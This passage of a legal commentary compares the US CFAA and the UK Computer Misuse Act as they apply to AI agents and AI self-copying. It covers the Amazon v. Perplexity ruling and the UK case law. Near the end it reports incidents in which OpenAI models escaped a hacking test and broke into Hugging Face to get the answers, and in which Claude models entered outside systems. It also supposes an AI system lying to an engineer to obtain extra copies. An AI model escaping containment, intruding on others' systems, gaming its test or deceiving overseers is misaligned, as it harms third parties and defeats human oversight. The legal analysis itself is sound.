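The default could also lie somewhere between open and closed. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary for Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, proposes a starting assumption that *AI agents* are authorized. These systems carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. The proposal responds to Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling in that case did not decide the question of authorization (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026).

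Under Wu's rule, a company whose agent follows a user's instructions would be presumed to share that user's permission. A platform could rebut the presumption by showing that the company used a particular visit for its own ends, such as gathering data for a separate project with the user's login.

Wu's first argument is from agency law, which lets account holders act through others and gives those others as much authority as the task requires. Wu also reads *Van Buren* to mean that people who may enter a site do not lose that right by choosing a tool the site's owner dislikes. A 2018 Ninth Circuit decision provides some precedent for this. Rimini Street, a support company, had used automated tools to download Oracle's files for customers entitled to them, although Oracle's terms forbade the tools. The court found no violation of California's computer crime statute. Wu's last argument is about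 fair warning. Without a presumption, a purchase might be a federal crime depending on which machine the software runs on and whether the platform has objected to it, which the user may have no way of knowing.

*Power Ventures* is a difficulty for Wu. Facebook's users had agreed to what Power did, but the court held that their agreement was no longer enough once Facebook refused. Wu could perhaps reach the same result, because Power was promoting itself and so might fall within the exception. But Graber reasoned that Facebook had a say over its own servers, and that applies equally to an agent that faithfully runs its user's errand. The argument from fair warning is also weakest here, since a company that has received a letter like Facebook's knows that the platform objects.

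Proof would also be a problem because, as Wu concedes, the errand depends on an instruction the platform never sees. The suggested answer is that platforms can examine the requests that reach their servers and get the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. But a platform would then have to sue before it knew whether it had a case. The rule would also make liability depend on whose purpose a visit served, and courts have mostly tried to keep purpose out of the CFAA since *Van Buren*.

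Wu does not discuss copying. If a court applied the presumption to it, an agent that started five copies of itself to finish a user's task sooner would be presumed to have approval for all five, and anyone who objected would have to show that the copies did something other than the task. A clause that requires "explicit" approval is hard to reconcile with this presumption, because the user approved the task, but nobody explicitly approved the copies unless the request mentioned them.

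## The UK definition: entitlement, consent and knowledge

The CMA specifies who can give permission to use a computer, while American judges had to work this out themselves. The British definition settles some of the points that divided American courts, but British judges still disagreed about how far a permission goes when nobody has stated its limits.

Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act (CMA) after a prosecution under an older law failed. Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold had used passwords without permission to get into mailboxes on Prestel, an early online service, and a court convicted them under a forgery statute. In April 1988 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, overturned the convictions. According to the All Party Parliamentary Internet Group's 2004 review of the CMA, the Lords agreed with a lower court that the case was a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts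 into a statute written for something else. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended new offences in 1989.

### The basic offence

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to cause a computer "to perform any function" with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intruder need not succeed. Someone who types in a guessed password has probably committed the offence even if the computer rejects it, because checking a password is a function. American judges had disagreed about whether a person who got no further than a password prompt had accessed anything, and the British wording avoids that problem. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

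Section 17(2) defines access to include using a program, displaying data, and altering or erasing either one. Copying either one to another place is itself a form of access. Suppose an engineer is allowed to run an AI model but knows that she is not allowed to copy its weights. If she copies them onto a portable drive, the wording appears to cover her, even though she logged in lawfully.

Under section 17(5), access is unauthorised if the person is not "entitled to control access of the kind in question" and lacks consent from anyone who is. In their textbook chapter *Computer misuse offences*, Ormerod and Laird (2021) take "control" to mean the power to "authorise and forbid". The Court of Appeal read the word similarly in a case about intercepted emails. According to LCCSA's summary, *R v Clifford Stanford* (2006), a right to control a system is wider than a right to operate or use it.

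The UK definition would have simplified *Nosal II*, the American case about a borrowed password. The employee who lent her login to former colleagues was entitled to use her employer's database, but probably not to decide who else could. Her consent would therefore not have authorized their access, and the judges would not have needed to argue over dictionary definitions of "authorization".

The definition is more permissive where several people share control, because any one of them can consent. If a developer and its customer were both entitled to control the copying of a model, the customer could allow a copy over the developer's objection. But the Act does not define "entitled", so whether the customer has that right would depend on contracts and other law, and the parties could easily disagree about it.

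Nor does a person have consent to use a computer just because someone else left it logged in. In a 2001 case that Ormerod and Laird cite, a man used computers that earlier users had left logged in. He compared this to reading a discarded newspaper, but he lost the case.

Under a provision of UK law in force since 1995, an owner also cannot make police access unauthorised by withholding consent from officers because they are officers. The drafters of an approval clause might want a similar rule for a regulator who needs a copy of an AI system as evidence.

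### What the accused must know

The accused must know that the access is unauthorised, so someone who believes they have permission does not commit the offence, even if the belief is unreasonable. Ormerod and Laird argue that people who deliberately avoid checking their authority should count as knowing that they lack it. They do not think it is enough that someone thought they might be exceeding their authority.

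American judges had to find similar protection in other statutory language. In *Durenleau*, Judge Ambro relied on "intentionally" to excuse an employee who thought her supervisors wanted her to use a colleague's login. Under the CMA, her belief would itself have been a defence to the basic offence. The CMA's knowledge requirement also addresses much of Judge Ikuta's concern in *Brekka* about employees who have no reason to know that their permission has ended.

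A knowledge requirement would work less well in a rule about AI copying. A developer that did not monitor its servers might never know about an unapproved copy. It would then be less exposed to liability than a developer that kept careful logs, unless a court found that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

### Damage and tools

Section 3 originally covered unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, and prosecutors used it against the virus writer Christopher Pile. Parliament replaced it in 2006 with a wider offence, which took effect in England and Wales in 2008. Section 3A, which covers tools, came in at the same time.

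| Section | Act | Mental element | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function in order to get unauthorised access | Intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| 3 | Doing any unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer, program or data or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
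| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining a tool for computer misuse | Intends the tool for an offence or, when supplying it, believes that someone will probably use it for one | 2 years |

Section 3ZA, a further offence added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the worst cases.

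Consent comes from different people under sections 1 and 3. Under section 1, consent to access must come from someone who controls access to the program or data. Under section 3, consent to an act must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done. For AI copying, the first would normally be the developer, who controls the weights, and the second would be the cloud provider, who runs the machines. A court would not have to pick a single "owner" for both, a problem the American cases leave unresolved.

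The new section 3 has critics. It covers recklessness, which the Law Commission had not wanted to punish because people can modify a computer's contents inadvertently. MacEwan (2008), in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, says that the government's bill also left out recklessness until a late amendment in July 2006. He adds that the European agreements behind the reform required a ban only on "serious" interference, a word Parliament omitted. Ormerod and Laird ask how much slower a program must run before someone has impaired it.

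Section 3A is the closest the Act comes to a capability rule, since a person can commit the offence without touching anyone else's computer. But liability depends on what the maker or supplier intends or believes. The IDAIS red line on systems "able to" copy themselves has no such requirement. Under wording like section 3A's, a developer who released a model without expecting anyone to misuse it would not be liable, even if the model turned out to be able to copy itself.

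### Two police officers and a computer operator

The first serious dispute about section 17(5) involved facts much like Van Buren's. A married couple named Bignell, both police officers, wanted for private reasons to know who owned two cars. Six times they asked operators of the Police National Computer to look up information. The Police Commissioner had reserved the computer for police purposes, and the Bignells knew it. They misled the operators about why they were asking.

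A magistrate convicted the couple under section 1, but the Crown Court allowed their appeal, and the High Court upheld that decision in 1997. The case summary, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Bignell and Another*, gives two reasons. One was that the officers had not used the computer themselves but had asked an operator to use it. The operator had stayed within his authority, because his job was to answer officers' requests made in proper form.

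The judges' other, much broader reason was that Parliament had aimed the Act at people who break into computers, so someone with general permission to use a computer did not commit the offence by using it for a forbidden purpose. They also accepted that the officers were entitled to "control" access, because the officers were allowed to obtain information from the system. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of forbidden purposes in *Van Buren* 24 years later, though it was interpreting a differently worded statute.

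MacEwan objects that permission covers what people do in a place as well as the place itself. He borrows an analogy from the criminal lawyer J.C. Smith, in which a guest who may enter a study to read the books has no permission to go in and drink the sherry. Justice Thomas made much the same argument in his *Van Buren* dissent. The Law Commission had also written in 1989 that the offence was mainly for remote hackers but was "apt to cover the employee or insider as well".

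### Accounts outside the analyst's work

The House of Lords reconsidered *Bignell* two years later in an extradition case, *Allison*. American prosecutors accused Allison of conspiring with a credit analyst at American Express in Plantation, Florida. The analyst was authorised to look at the records of customers who owed the company money, but the system also let her open accounts she had not been assigned. She opened some and passed on information that her accomplices used to forge credit cards and obtain large sums.

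The magistrate followed *Bignell* and refused to send Allison for extradition on the two charges of conspiring to get unauthorised access, and the High Court agreed. Both treated permission to see some data as permission to see other data of the same kind. On their reading, an analyst who had permission to open one customer's account also had permission to open the rest.

On 5 August 1999 the House of Lords reversed that ruling. According to the law report in SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), the question was whether the analyst had authority to access "the actual data involved". The phrase "of the kind in question" refers to kinds of access, such as reading or altering, not kinds of data. The analyst knew she had no permission to open those particular accounts.

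The Lords also corrected *Bignell* on the meaning of control. The earlier court had treated control as the right to operate the computer, rather than the right to authorise access. On the earlier court's reading, practically anyone with a valid login would control access, and an insider could hardly ever commit the offence.

Lord Hobhouse nevertheless thought the result in *Bignell* was "probably right", for the narrower reason that the operator had made the search and had authority to answer requests from officers. MacEwan finds this unconvincing because of the English criminal law doctrine of *innocent agency*, under which a person who gets an unwitting helper to carry out a crime counts as having committed it. The operators did not know the real reason for the searches, so MacEwan would have treated the Bignells as having made the searches themselves. Otherwise an officer who can be guilty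 for running a search for private purposes could avoid liability by lying to an operator who runs it for him.

MacEwan has the better argument, and the gap matters for AI copying. Suppose a system tells an engineer that it needs ten more copies to serve customers, but it will use them for something else. She has authority to start copies and does so. A court that reasoned as Lord Hobhouse did about the operator would find that she acted within her authority and that the copies were approved. A drafter could close this gap by providing that approval obtained by deception does not count.

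### How *Allison* compares with *Van Buren*

Both courts accepted that a person can be allowed to access some data on a system but not the rest. In *Allison*, permission covered some customer accounts and not others, although all were the same kind of record. If a court followed *Allison*, permission to copy an AI system would presumably be just as specific, so approval to copy one version of a model would not extend to the next version, even if the two were nearly identical.

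The courts differ over whether an employer's instructions can make access to data unauthorised when no technical barrier prevents it. Nothing technical stopped the American Express analyst from opening the other accounts, and the only limit was the work her employer had assigned her. Under Ambro's reasoning in *Durenleau*, such an assignment would not count as a barrier to access. The US Supreme Court left the question open in footnote 8, but the House of Lords had in effect already decided that an employer's instructions can be enough in the UK.

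*Allison* is less clear about whether purpose matters, because the analyst lacked permission to open those accounts for any reason. MacEwan thinks the decision supports convicting police officers who themselves search the national computer for private purposes. If he is right, Van Buren would probably have been guilty under the CMA, because he knew his department forbade the search.

### Permission to send email, but not five million emails

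The British case closest to runaway copying is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic & General dismissed him after three months' work. On 30 January 2004 he started a program called Avalanche, set to "mail until stopped". It sent the company about half a million emails, most in the name of its human resources manager. Each was copied to other employees, and the company's servers received an estimated five million messages. The last email read "it won't stop". Lennon told police he had wanted to cause a "bit of a mess up".

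Prosecutors charged him under the original section 3. His lawyers accepted that the emails had modified the servers by adding data to them, but argued that the company had consented because a mail server exists to receive mail. A district judge agreed and dismissed the case, reasoning that if each email was authorised, all of them were. According to SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks and Computer Misuse* (2006), he saw no cut-off at which further emails became unauthorised.

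The High Court sent the case back. Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone who runs a mail server impliedly consents to receive email. A householder similarly consents to visitors walking up the path, but not to a burglar doing so or to having the letter box "choked with rubbish". Jack held that the company's consent did not cover emails whose purpose was to disrupt its system.

He also suggested a simple check, which was to consider how the manager would have responded if Lennon had asked her permission. She would have wondered why he bothered to ask to send one email about his dismissal, but she would have refused to let him send half a million.

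Lord Justice Keene agreed with the result, but he based the limit of consent on the emails' probable effect rather than on their purpose, as Jack had. He thought the company might have consented to emails it merely did not want if it had not set its server to block them. But it had not consented to emails "in a quantity and at a speed" likely to overwhelm the server.

Neither judge said how many emails were too many. Lennon's barrister argued that this made the law too uncertain, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody could say which email turned a lawful series into a crime. Jack replied that Lennon had meant to disrupt the server from the start and had started the whole series with a single action, so the court should judge his conduct as a whole rather than email by email. He added that he would have rejected the argument in any case, but did not explain why.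 His answer works for a deliberate attack, but would not help with a sender who began with a proper purpose and went on too long.

The district judge still had to decide whether Lennon knew that the emails were unauthorised. Jack proposed asking what answer Lennon would have expected from the company. Because Lennon pleaded guilty, no court ruled on what he knew. Pinsent Masons reported that he was sentenced to a curfew. The new section 3 no longer requires a modification, and it expressly treats a series of acts as one act. Ormerod and Laird point out that the new section does not deal with arguments about consent, so a defendant could still make the one Lennon made.

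Suppose an engineer tells an AI system to use as many machines as a job needs, and it starts fifty copies. Under Jack's approach, the copies would be unapproved if the system made them for another purpose. Under Keene's approach, they would be unapproved if they were likely to overwhelm the servers. Keene's limit is easier to check, but it would miss the copies that worry people most, because a system could run thousands of them on idle machines without slowing anything down.

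Jack's imagined request to the manager is more useful here, because it depends on what the engineer would have said and not on the system's motives. It would still leave room for argument about the fifteenth or twentieth copy, because the engineer might have said it depended on the cost. It was unrealistic to expect Lennon to telephone the company for permission, but a rule could require an AI system to ask before it makes more than a stated number of copies.

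### Private rules and security research

Wilson's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (2019), argues that section 1 is too broad. Owners can set the limits of authorization through terms of service and internal policies, so conduct that would otherwise only breach a civil right becomes a crime because the person used a computer. Wilson also argues that a computer's owner can divide permission much more finely than an owner of physical property can, down to specific data.

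*Allison* strengthens this criticism, because if permission applies separately to each piece of data and an instruction can withhold it, employers can create very detailed criminal prohibitions. The knowledge requirement protects people who have never seen the rule, including most visitors who click through a website's terms, but it does little to protect an employee who has read the staff handbook.

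People who test the security of other people's systems are also at risk, because they usually know they have no permission. In October 2005 a court convicted Dan Cuthbert, a professional security tester, of unauthorised access to a website that collected donations for victims of the Asian tsunami (SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions* discusses the case). Ormerod and Laird report a wider concern that the current section 3 could criminalise legitimate work by security consultants.

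Good motives are no defence under section 1. In *Coltman* (2018), a National Health Service employee used a colleague's computer to open a file he had no permission to see, and passed the material to a news agency. He said he had acted in the public interest. The Court of Appeal held that section 1 contains no public interest defence and that human rights law did not require judges to add one.

Researchers have therefore campaigned for Parliament to write a defence into the Act. One possible model is the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to obtain personal data without consent but lets the accused prove that doing so was in the public interest. Such a defence would bind the courts, unlike the US Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith researchers.

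The published text of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, last modified in February 2023 according to the official record, still has no research defence. In July 2026 the heads of two UK policing agencies called for a different reform, new Cybercrime Risk Orders, and cited the prosecution over a hack of Transport for London (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*).

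### What an approval clause could borrow

The most useful feature of the UK definition is that it specifies who can consent. If an approval clause required approval from a person entitled to control the copying of that system, rather than from any human, a thief who had stolen the weights could not give it, and an ordinary user probably could not either. Developers and customers would still argue about who was entitled unless their contracts or the clause settled it.

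The UK definition's distinction between kinds of access would also work well in a ban on AI self-copying. A developer could let a customer run a model but not copy it, and an operator could approve stored backups but not more running copies. The clause would have to name stored and running copies separately, because the definition of replication includes both.

Copies can cross borders quickly, and the CMA's jurisdiction rules offer a workable way to handle this. The basic offence covers cases where either the accused or the target computer was in the relevant part of the UK. Since 2015 the Act has also covered British nationals who act abroad, if their conduct is also a crime there. An approval clause could apply in the same way to a copy that a system in London starts on a server overseas.

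The Act also has no equivalent of the CFAA provision that lets companies sue. British judges have therefore not had to interpret the offence in disputes between competitors, where many of the broad American readings began. An approval clause that did not allow private lawsuits might avoid some similarly broad readings, but only the authorities could enforce it.

Disputes over the Act still reached the appeal courts. MacEwan recounts that the first prosecution raised doubts about whether the offence covered someone who used the target computer directly rather than through another machine, and the Court of Appeal had to confirm that it did. *Bignell*, *Allison* and *Lennon* followed, even though the judges in each case had a statutory definition to apply.

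Prosecutors seldom used the Act, so it is also hard to tell how much credit the definition deserves for the cases that never arose. MacEwan counts only 214 defendants in England and Wales from 1990 to 2006 whose main charge was under the CMA, of whom 161 were found guilty. One reason for the low number of prosecutions was that companies avoided reporting attacks for fear of bad publicity. AI developers would have a similar reason to keep quiet about an unapproved copy, and often nobody else would know that it existed. A duty to report, such as the one in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, may therefore matter as much to enforcement as a careful definition of consent.

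## When software acts: who accessed, and who intended it?

In most of the cases so far, nobody disputed who had used the computer. Van Buren typed in the licence plate, and Lennon started the program that sent the emails. The main exception is the Bignells, who had an operator search for them. When software works out its own steps, two questions arise that rarely did with human defendants: who accessed the computer, and whether anyone intended the access. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit answered the first question for an AI shopping assistant. The second had become urgent in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems.

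### How the Comet assistant shopped

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. Like Chrome, Comet runs on the user's own computer, but it also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things when the user asks.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how this worked on Amazon's site. Suppose a user asks for a box of batteries. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back the next instruction, such as to click on a product. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page, and the cycle repeats until the batteries are in the basket. Perplexity's servers choose the clicks, but only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with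 Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Browsers normally send each website a line of text, the *user-agent string*, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, and Amazon said such a string would have let it block the Assistant.

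According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it also put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to evade it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter. In November it sued under subsection (a)(2) of the CFAA and under California's computer crime statute.

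### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, a trial judge in the Northern District of California, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's accounts while the case continued. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Power Ventures*, which held that Facebook's users could no longer authorize a company's access once Facebook had objected.

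The facts of the two cases look alike. Account holders had agreed to the access, the platform had sent a letter and put up a block, and the other company had found a way around the block. But *Power Ventures* helps Amazon only if Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's computers, and Chesney addressed that question only briefly in a short order.

The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to begin (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

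### "A tool, not a person"

At the hearing in June, the appeal judges asked who had accessed the site and whether Perplexity had the necessary intent. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then went in. He said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon pointed to Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

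On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, first considered whether Perplexity's own servers had accessed Amazon's. *Van Buren* had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so they had not entered Amazon's system. Smith relied for this description of the system on a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several allies including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

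Smith then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and he read "whoever" to mean a person. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On his reading, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

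Calling the Assistant a tool shows only that the software was not the offender. Morris's worm was also a tool, and nobody doubted that Morris had accessed the machines it reached. The word "whoever" includes companies, so Perplexity could also have accessed Amazon through a tool. The result depends on Smith's finding that the user was the one using the tool, and his reasons for that finding are weaker. The user chose the task, but Perplexity's servers determined each click, including clicks on pages that required the user's password. Amazon argued that servers directing an agent through private accounts are not passive. Smith answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to gaining entry.

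Two earlier cases did not settle the question. The *Power Ventures* judges assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook, and mostly analyzed authorization. Their assumption was reasonable, since Facebook had blocked Power's own internet addresses. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a trial judge found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Smith accepted that the Assistant was more active than that extension.

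California's statute was a harder test for Perplexity, because it also covers "causing to be accessed". A company whose servers send a program the command to click a link has, in ordinary English, helped to cause the access. Smith nevertheless held that the state and federal claims "rise and fall together", because both depend on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and he thought that person was the user. This is probably the least convincing part of the opinion. The British offence also requires causing a computer to perform a function, so a British court would not have to reason the same way, although it would still need to find the required intent and knowledge.

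### Lenity and the users

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity. Perplexity had acted at its customers' request, and Wu notes that the judges feared those customers could be prosecuted for conspiracy or for aiding and abetting if Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally. Smith doubted that Congress would have wanted to treat people who used a browser to shop as criminals.

Under McCarthy's answer, users are the ones who access Amazon. Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosted the post on his blog, asked in added comments whether Amazon could sue them instead. Under *Van Buren* and *Power Ventures*, a customer who merely breaks Amazon's terms by using an agent has probably not violated the CFAA, because Amazon still lets her into her own account. If Amazon closed the account and told her to stay away, she would be at greater legal risk than Perplexity.

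The judges also found against Amazon on the remaining grounds for an injunction. Amazon had argued that the Assistant made shopping worse and created security risks. SCC Online reports that the judges found the evidence of harm weak, partly because users who chose the Assistant would blame it, rather than Amazon, for a poor experience. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

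### When does the provider become the actor?

Smith kept the ruling narrow, writing that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and was deciding only what access means under the CFAA for this Assistant, on Amazon's site and on the evidence so far. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful harm. A footnote adds that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. The judges did not decide whether Amazon had effectively withdrawn authorization, so they did not assess the evaded barrier.

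They also left open what would happen if a provider had more control over its agent. Wu points out that many agents already run on the provider's own computers. If such an agent had bought the batteries, the provider's machine would have sent the requests to Amazon, and the result of Smith's first step would have been the opposite, even if the customer had typed the same instruction and received the same batteries.

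Lawyers quickly turned this into design advice. WSGR Data Advisor told companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites that their agents use. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, thought that designs in which the user's device contacts the website were less likely to cause trouble under the CFAA. A company can follow this advice without making its agent any safer or more obedient.

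Goldman doubted that courts could find a stable line. He wrote that his internet law students are surprised to learn that nobody has settled who takes the legally significant step online. In *Cablevision*, a television company let customers record programmes on its equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. But in 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers operated the software, while RMG routed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block.

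In his view, the *Perplexity* opinion leads judges to examine what a provider does to help its users, and to treat the provider as the actor once that help crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". This approach might reconcile the cases, but he expected inconsistent results and high legal costs. His worry seems justified, because Perplexity did more than most browser makers and, on Amazon's account, also worked to defeat a block, yet the court did not treat it as the actor.

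An AI system that copies itself would raise the same problem. Suppose a customer asks an agent to finish a large job, and the agent starts five copies of itself to save time. If the agent runs on the customer's computer and uses her cloud account, a court that followed *Perplexity* might find that she made the copies, though she never thought about copying. If it runs on the developer's servers, the court might find that the developer made them. A rule requiring human approval would then apply to different people depending on where the software runs.

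### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes Amazon's warning that website owners would lose the ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems. Amazon argued that owners are in the best position to guard against what such agents might do, and that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact. On 10 September the court refused, leaving the August ruling in place.

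Amazon's security concern is serious, because a shop owner who cannot tell customers from software has trouble spotting a faulty or hijacked agent, and the user who installed it may not notice the fault either. But the CFAA would give every large website a veto, backed by criminal penalties, over the software its customers use. Wu also notes that Amazon, while objecting to another company's agent, has its own "Buy for Me" feature that makes purchases on other retailers' sites.

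On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling relied heavily on an account of what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns that account and Amazon can prove it.

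The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent. People who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying an unauthorized AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. Constantin observes that Amazon's block and its new complaint both rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

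Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. hiQ won a preliminary ruling on scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but a trial judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray. The case ended in December 2022 with an agreed judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction against hiQ. But Amazon's customers are the people who have most clearly agreed to its terms, and a retailer has little wish to sue its customers. To win against an agent's maker, Amazon may have to show that the maker accepted the terms itself or wrongfully interfered with the customers' contracts.

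### Models that left their tests

Perplexity had also argued that any intention to enter a password-protected page belonged to the user who had asked for the purchase. In a brief described by MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), it added that neither building a browser nor responding automatically to users' requests amounts to intentional access. The judges did not need to rule on intent once they had found that Perplexity accessed nothing. EFF said that questions about an AI's "intent" were irrelevant because the Assistant was a tool.

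Those questions are harder to avoid when no user asked for the access. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes two disclosures of such access. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the closed test environment and, on 11 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own several days later.

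The models' task was to score as highly as possible on a test of hacking skill. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and attacked it to get them.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own security tests. The company found that several Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no connection.

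Some commentators on the OpenAI incident stressed how independently the models had acted. Others, quoted by Cohen and colleagues, called it "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to reduce the safeguards. Both descriptions can be accurate, and neither settles whether anyone committed a crime.

### The case against criminal intent

The *Perplexity* ruling would probably not help OpenAI argue that it did not access Hugging Face. No outside customer had set the models to work. OpenAI had built them, given them the task and run the test, so if the models were a tool, they were OpenAI's. This inference rests on a decision about a shopping assistant, which Smith warned against reading broadly.

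Intent is a much better defence, because (a)(2) covers only intentional access. According to the companies, the people running the tests did not want the models to reach any outside system and did not know that they had. ZwillGen reads *Perplexity* to mean that an AI agent cannot intentionally access a computer either. The intrusion may therefore have involved access to a victim's system without permission, but no person with the required intent.

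Companies can commit federal crimes, but a company's intent normally comes from an employee or another agent who acts for it. Agency law would give a prosecutor little support for counting the model as such an agent. Wu quotes the rule that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", since a program cannot have legal rights and duties of its own. Wu concludes that the intent the CFAA requires must come from a human, usually the user who gave the instruction.

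A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI's staff did intend hacking, because that was what they were testing, and only the target was unexpected. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one target to another, so a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. But the hacking that OpenAI's staff intended was lawful. Their test resembles a case in which a man fires at a target on a shooting range and kills a passer-by without having intended any crime.

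Homicide law can punish a careless marksman because it has lesser offences for reckless and, in many places, negligent killing, but the CFAA has no equivalent for reckless or negligent access.

### Does *Morris* fill the gap?

Cohen and colleagues think that existing law may apply to such companies anyway. They first cite *Morris*, in which the worm spread and did damage "without further direction from its creator". On this view, a developer who starts a dangerous program remains responsible even if the program then acts alone.

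Neither Morris nor OpenAI's staff meant to cause damage, but Morris did mean to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff meant the models to stay inside the test environment. A model's escape from a test therefore looks more like the accidental access that Congress chose not to punish in 1986 than like Morris's experiment.

The same difficulty affects *Bowen v. Porsche*, the paper's more recent example. Porsche remotely sent a car a software update, which caused damage that the company had not wanted. A trial judge in Georgia found that the owner had alleged enough intent for the suit to continue. But Porsche had chosen to send the update.

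They mainly propose using the recklessness offence in (a)(5)(B). A company that sets a highly capable model to attack software, deliberately turns off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the outside has arguably disregarded a known risk. That is plausibly reckless, but under this provision only the damage can be reckless. The access must still be intentional, as under the neighbouring (a)(5)(C).

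So the prosecution would have to argue for a broad reading of "intentionally", and the defendant would invoke lenity. Intent would be easier to prove against a company whose staff watched a model enter an outside system and let it continue, because a person would have made that choice. Repeated incidents might also change what a jury would infer. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company to have more difficulty claiming that it could not have foreseen the consequences. Foreseeing a risk is still different from intending the result, though the difference narrows as the risk approaches certainty.

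In June 2026, a month before the disclosures, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues see the order and the incidents together as a new source of risk for companies. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but a president cannot remove an element of a crime that Congress wrote. Even under the order, a company whose agent breaks into a bank on its own is a harder case than a person who sends an agent to do it.

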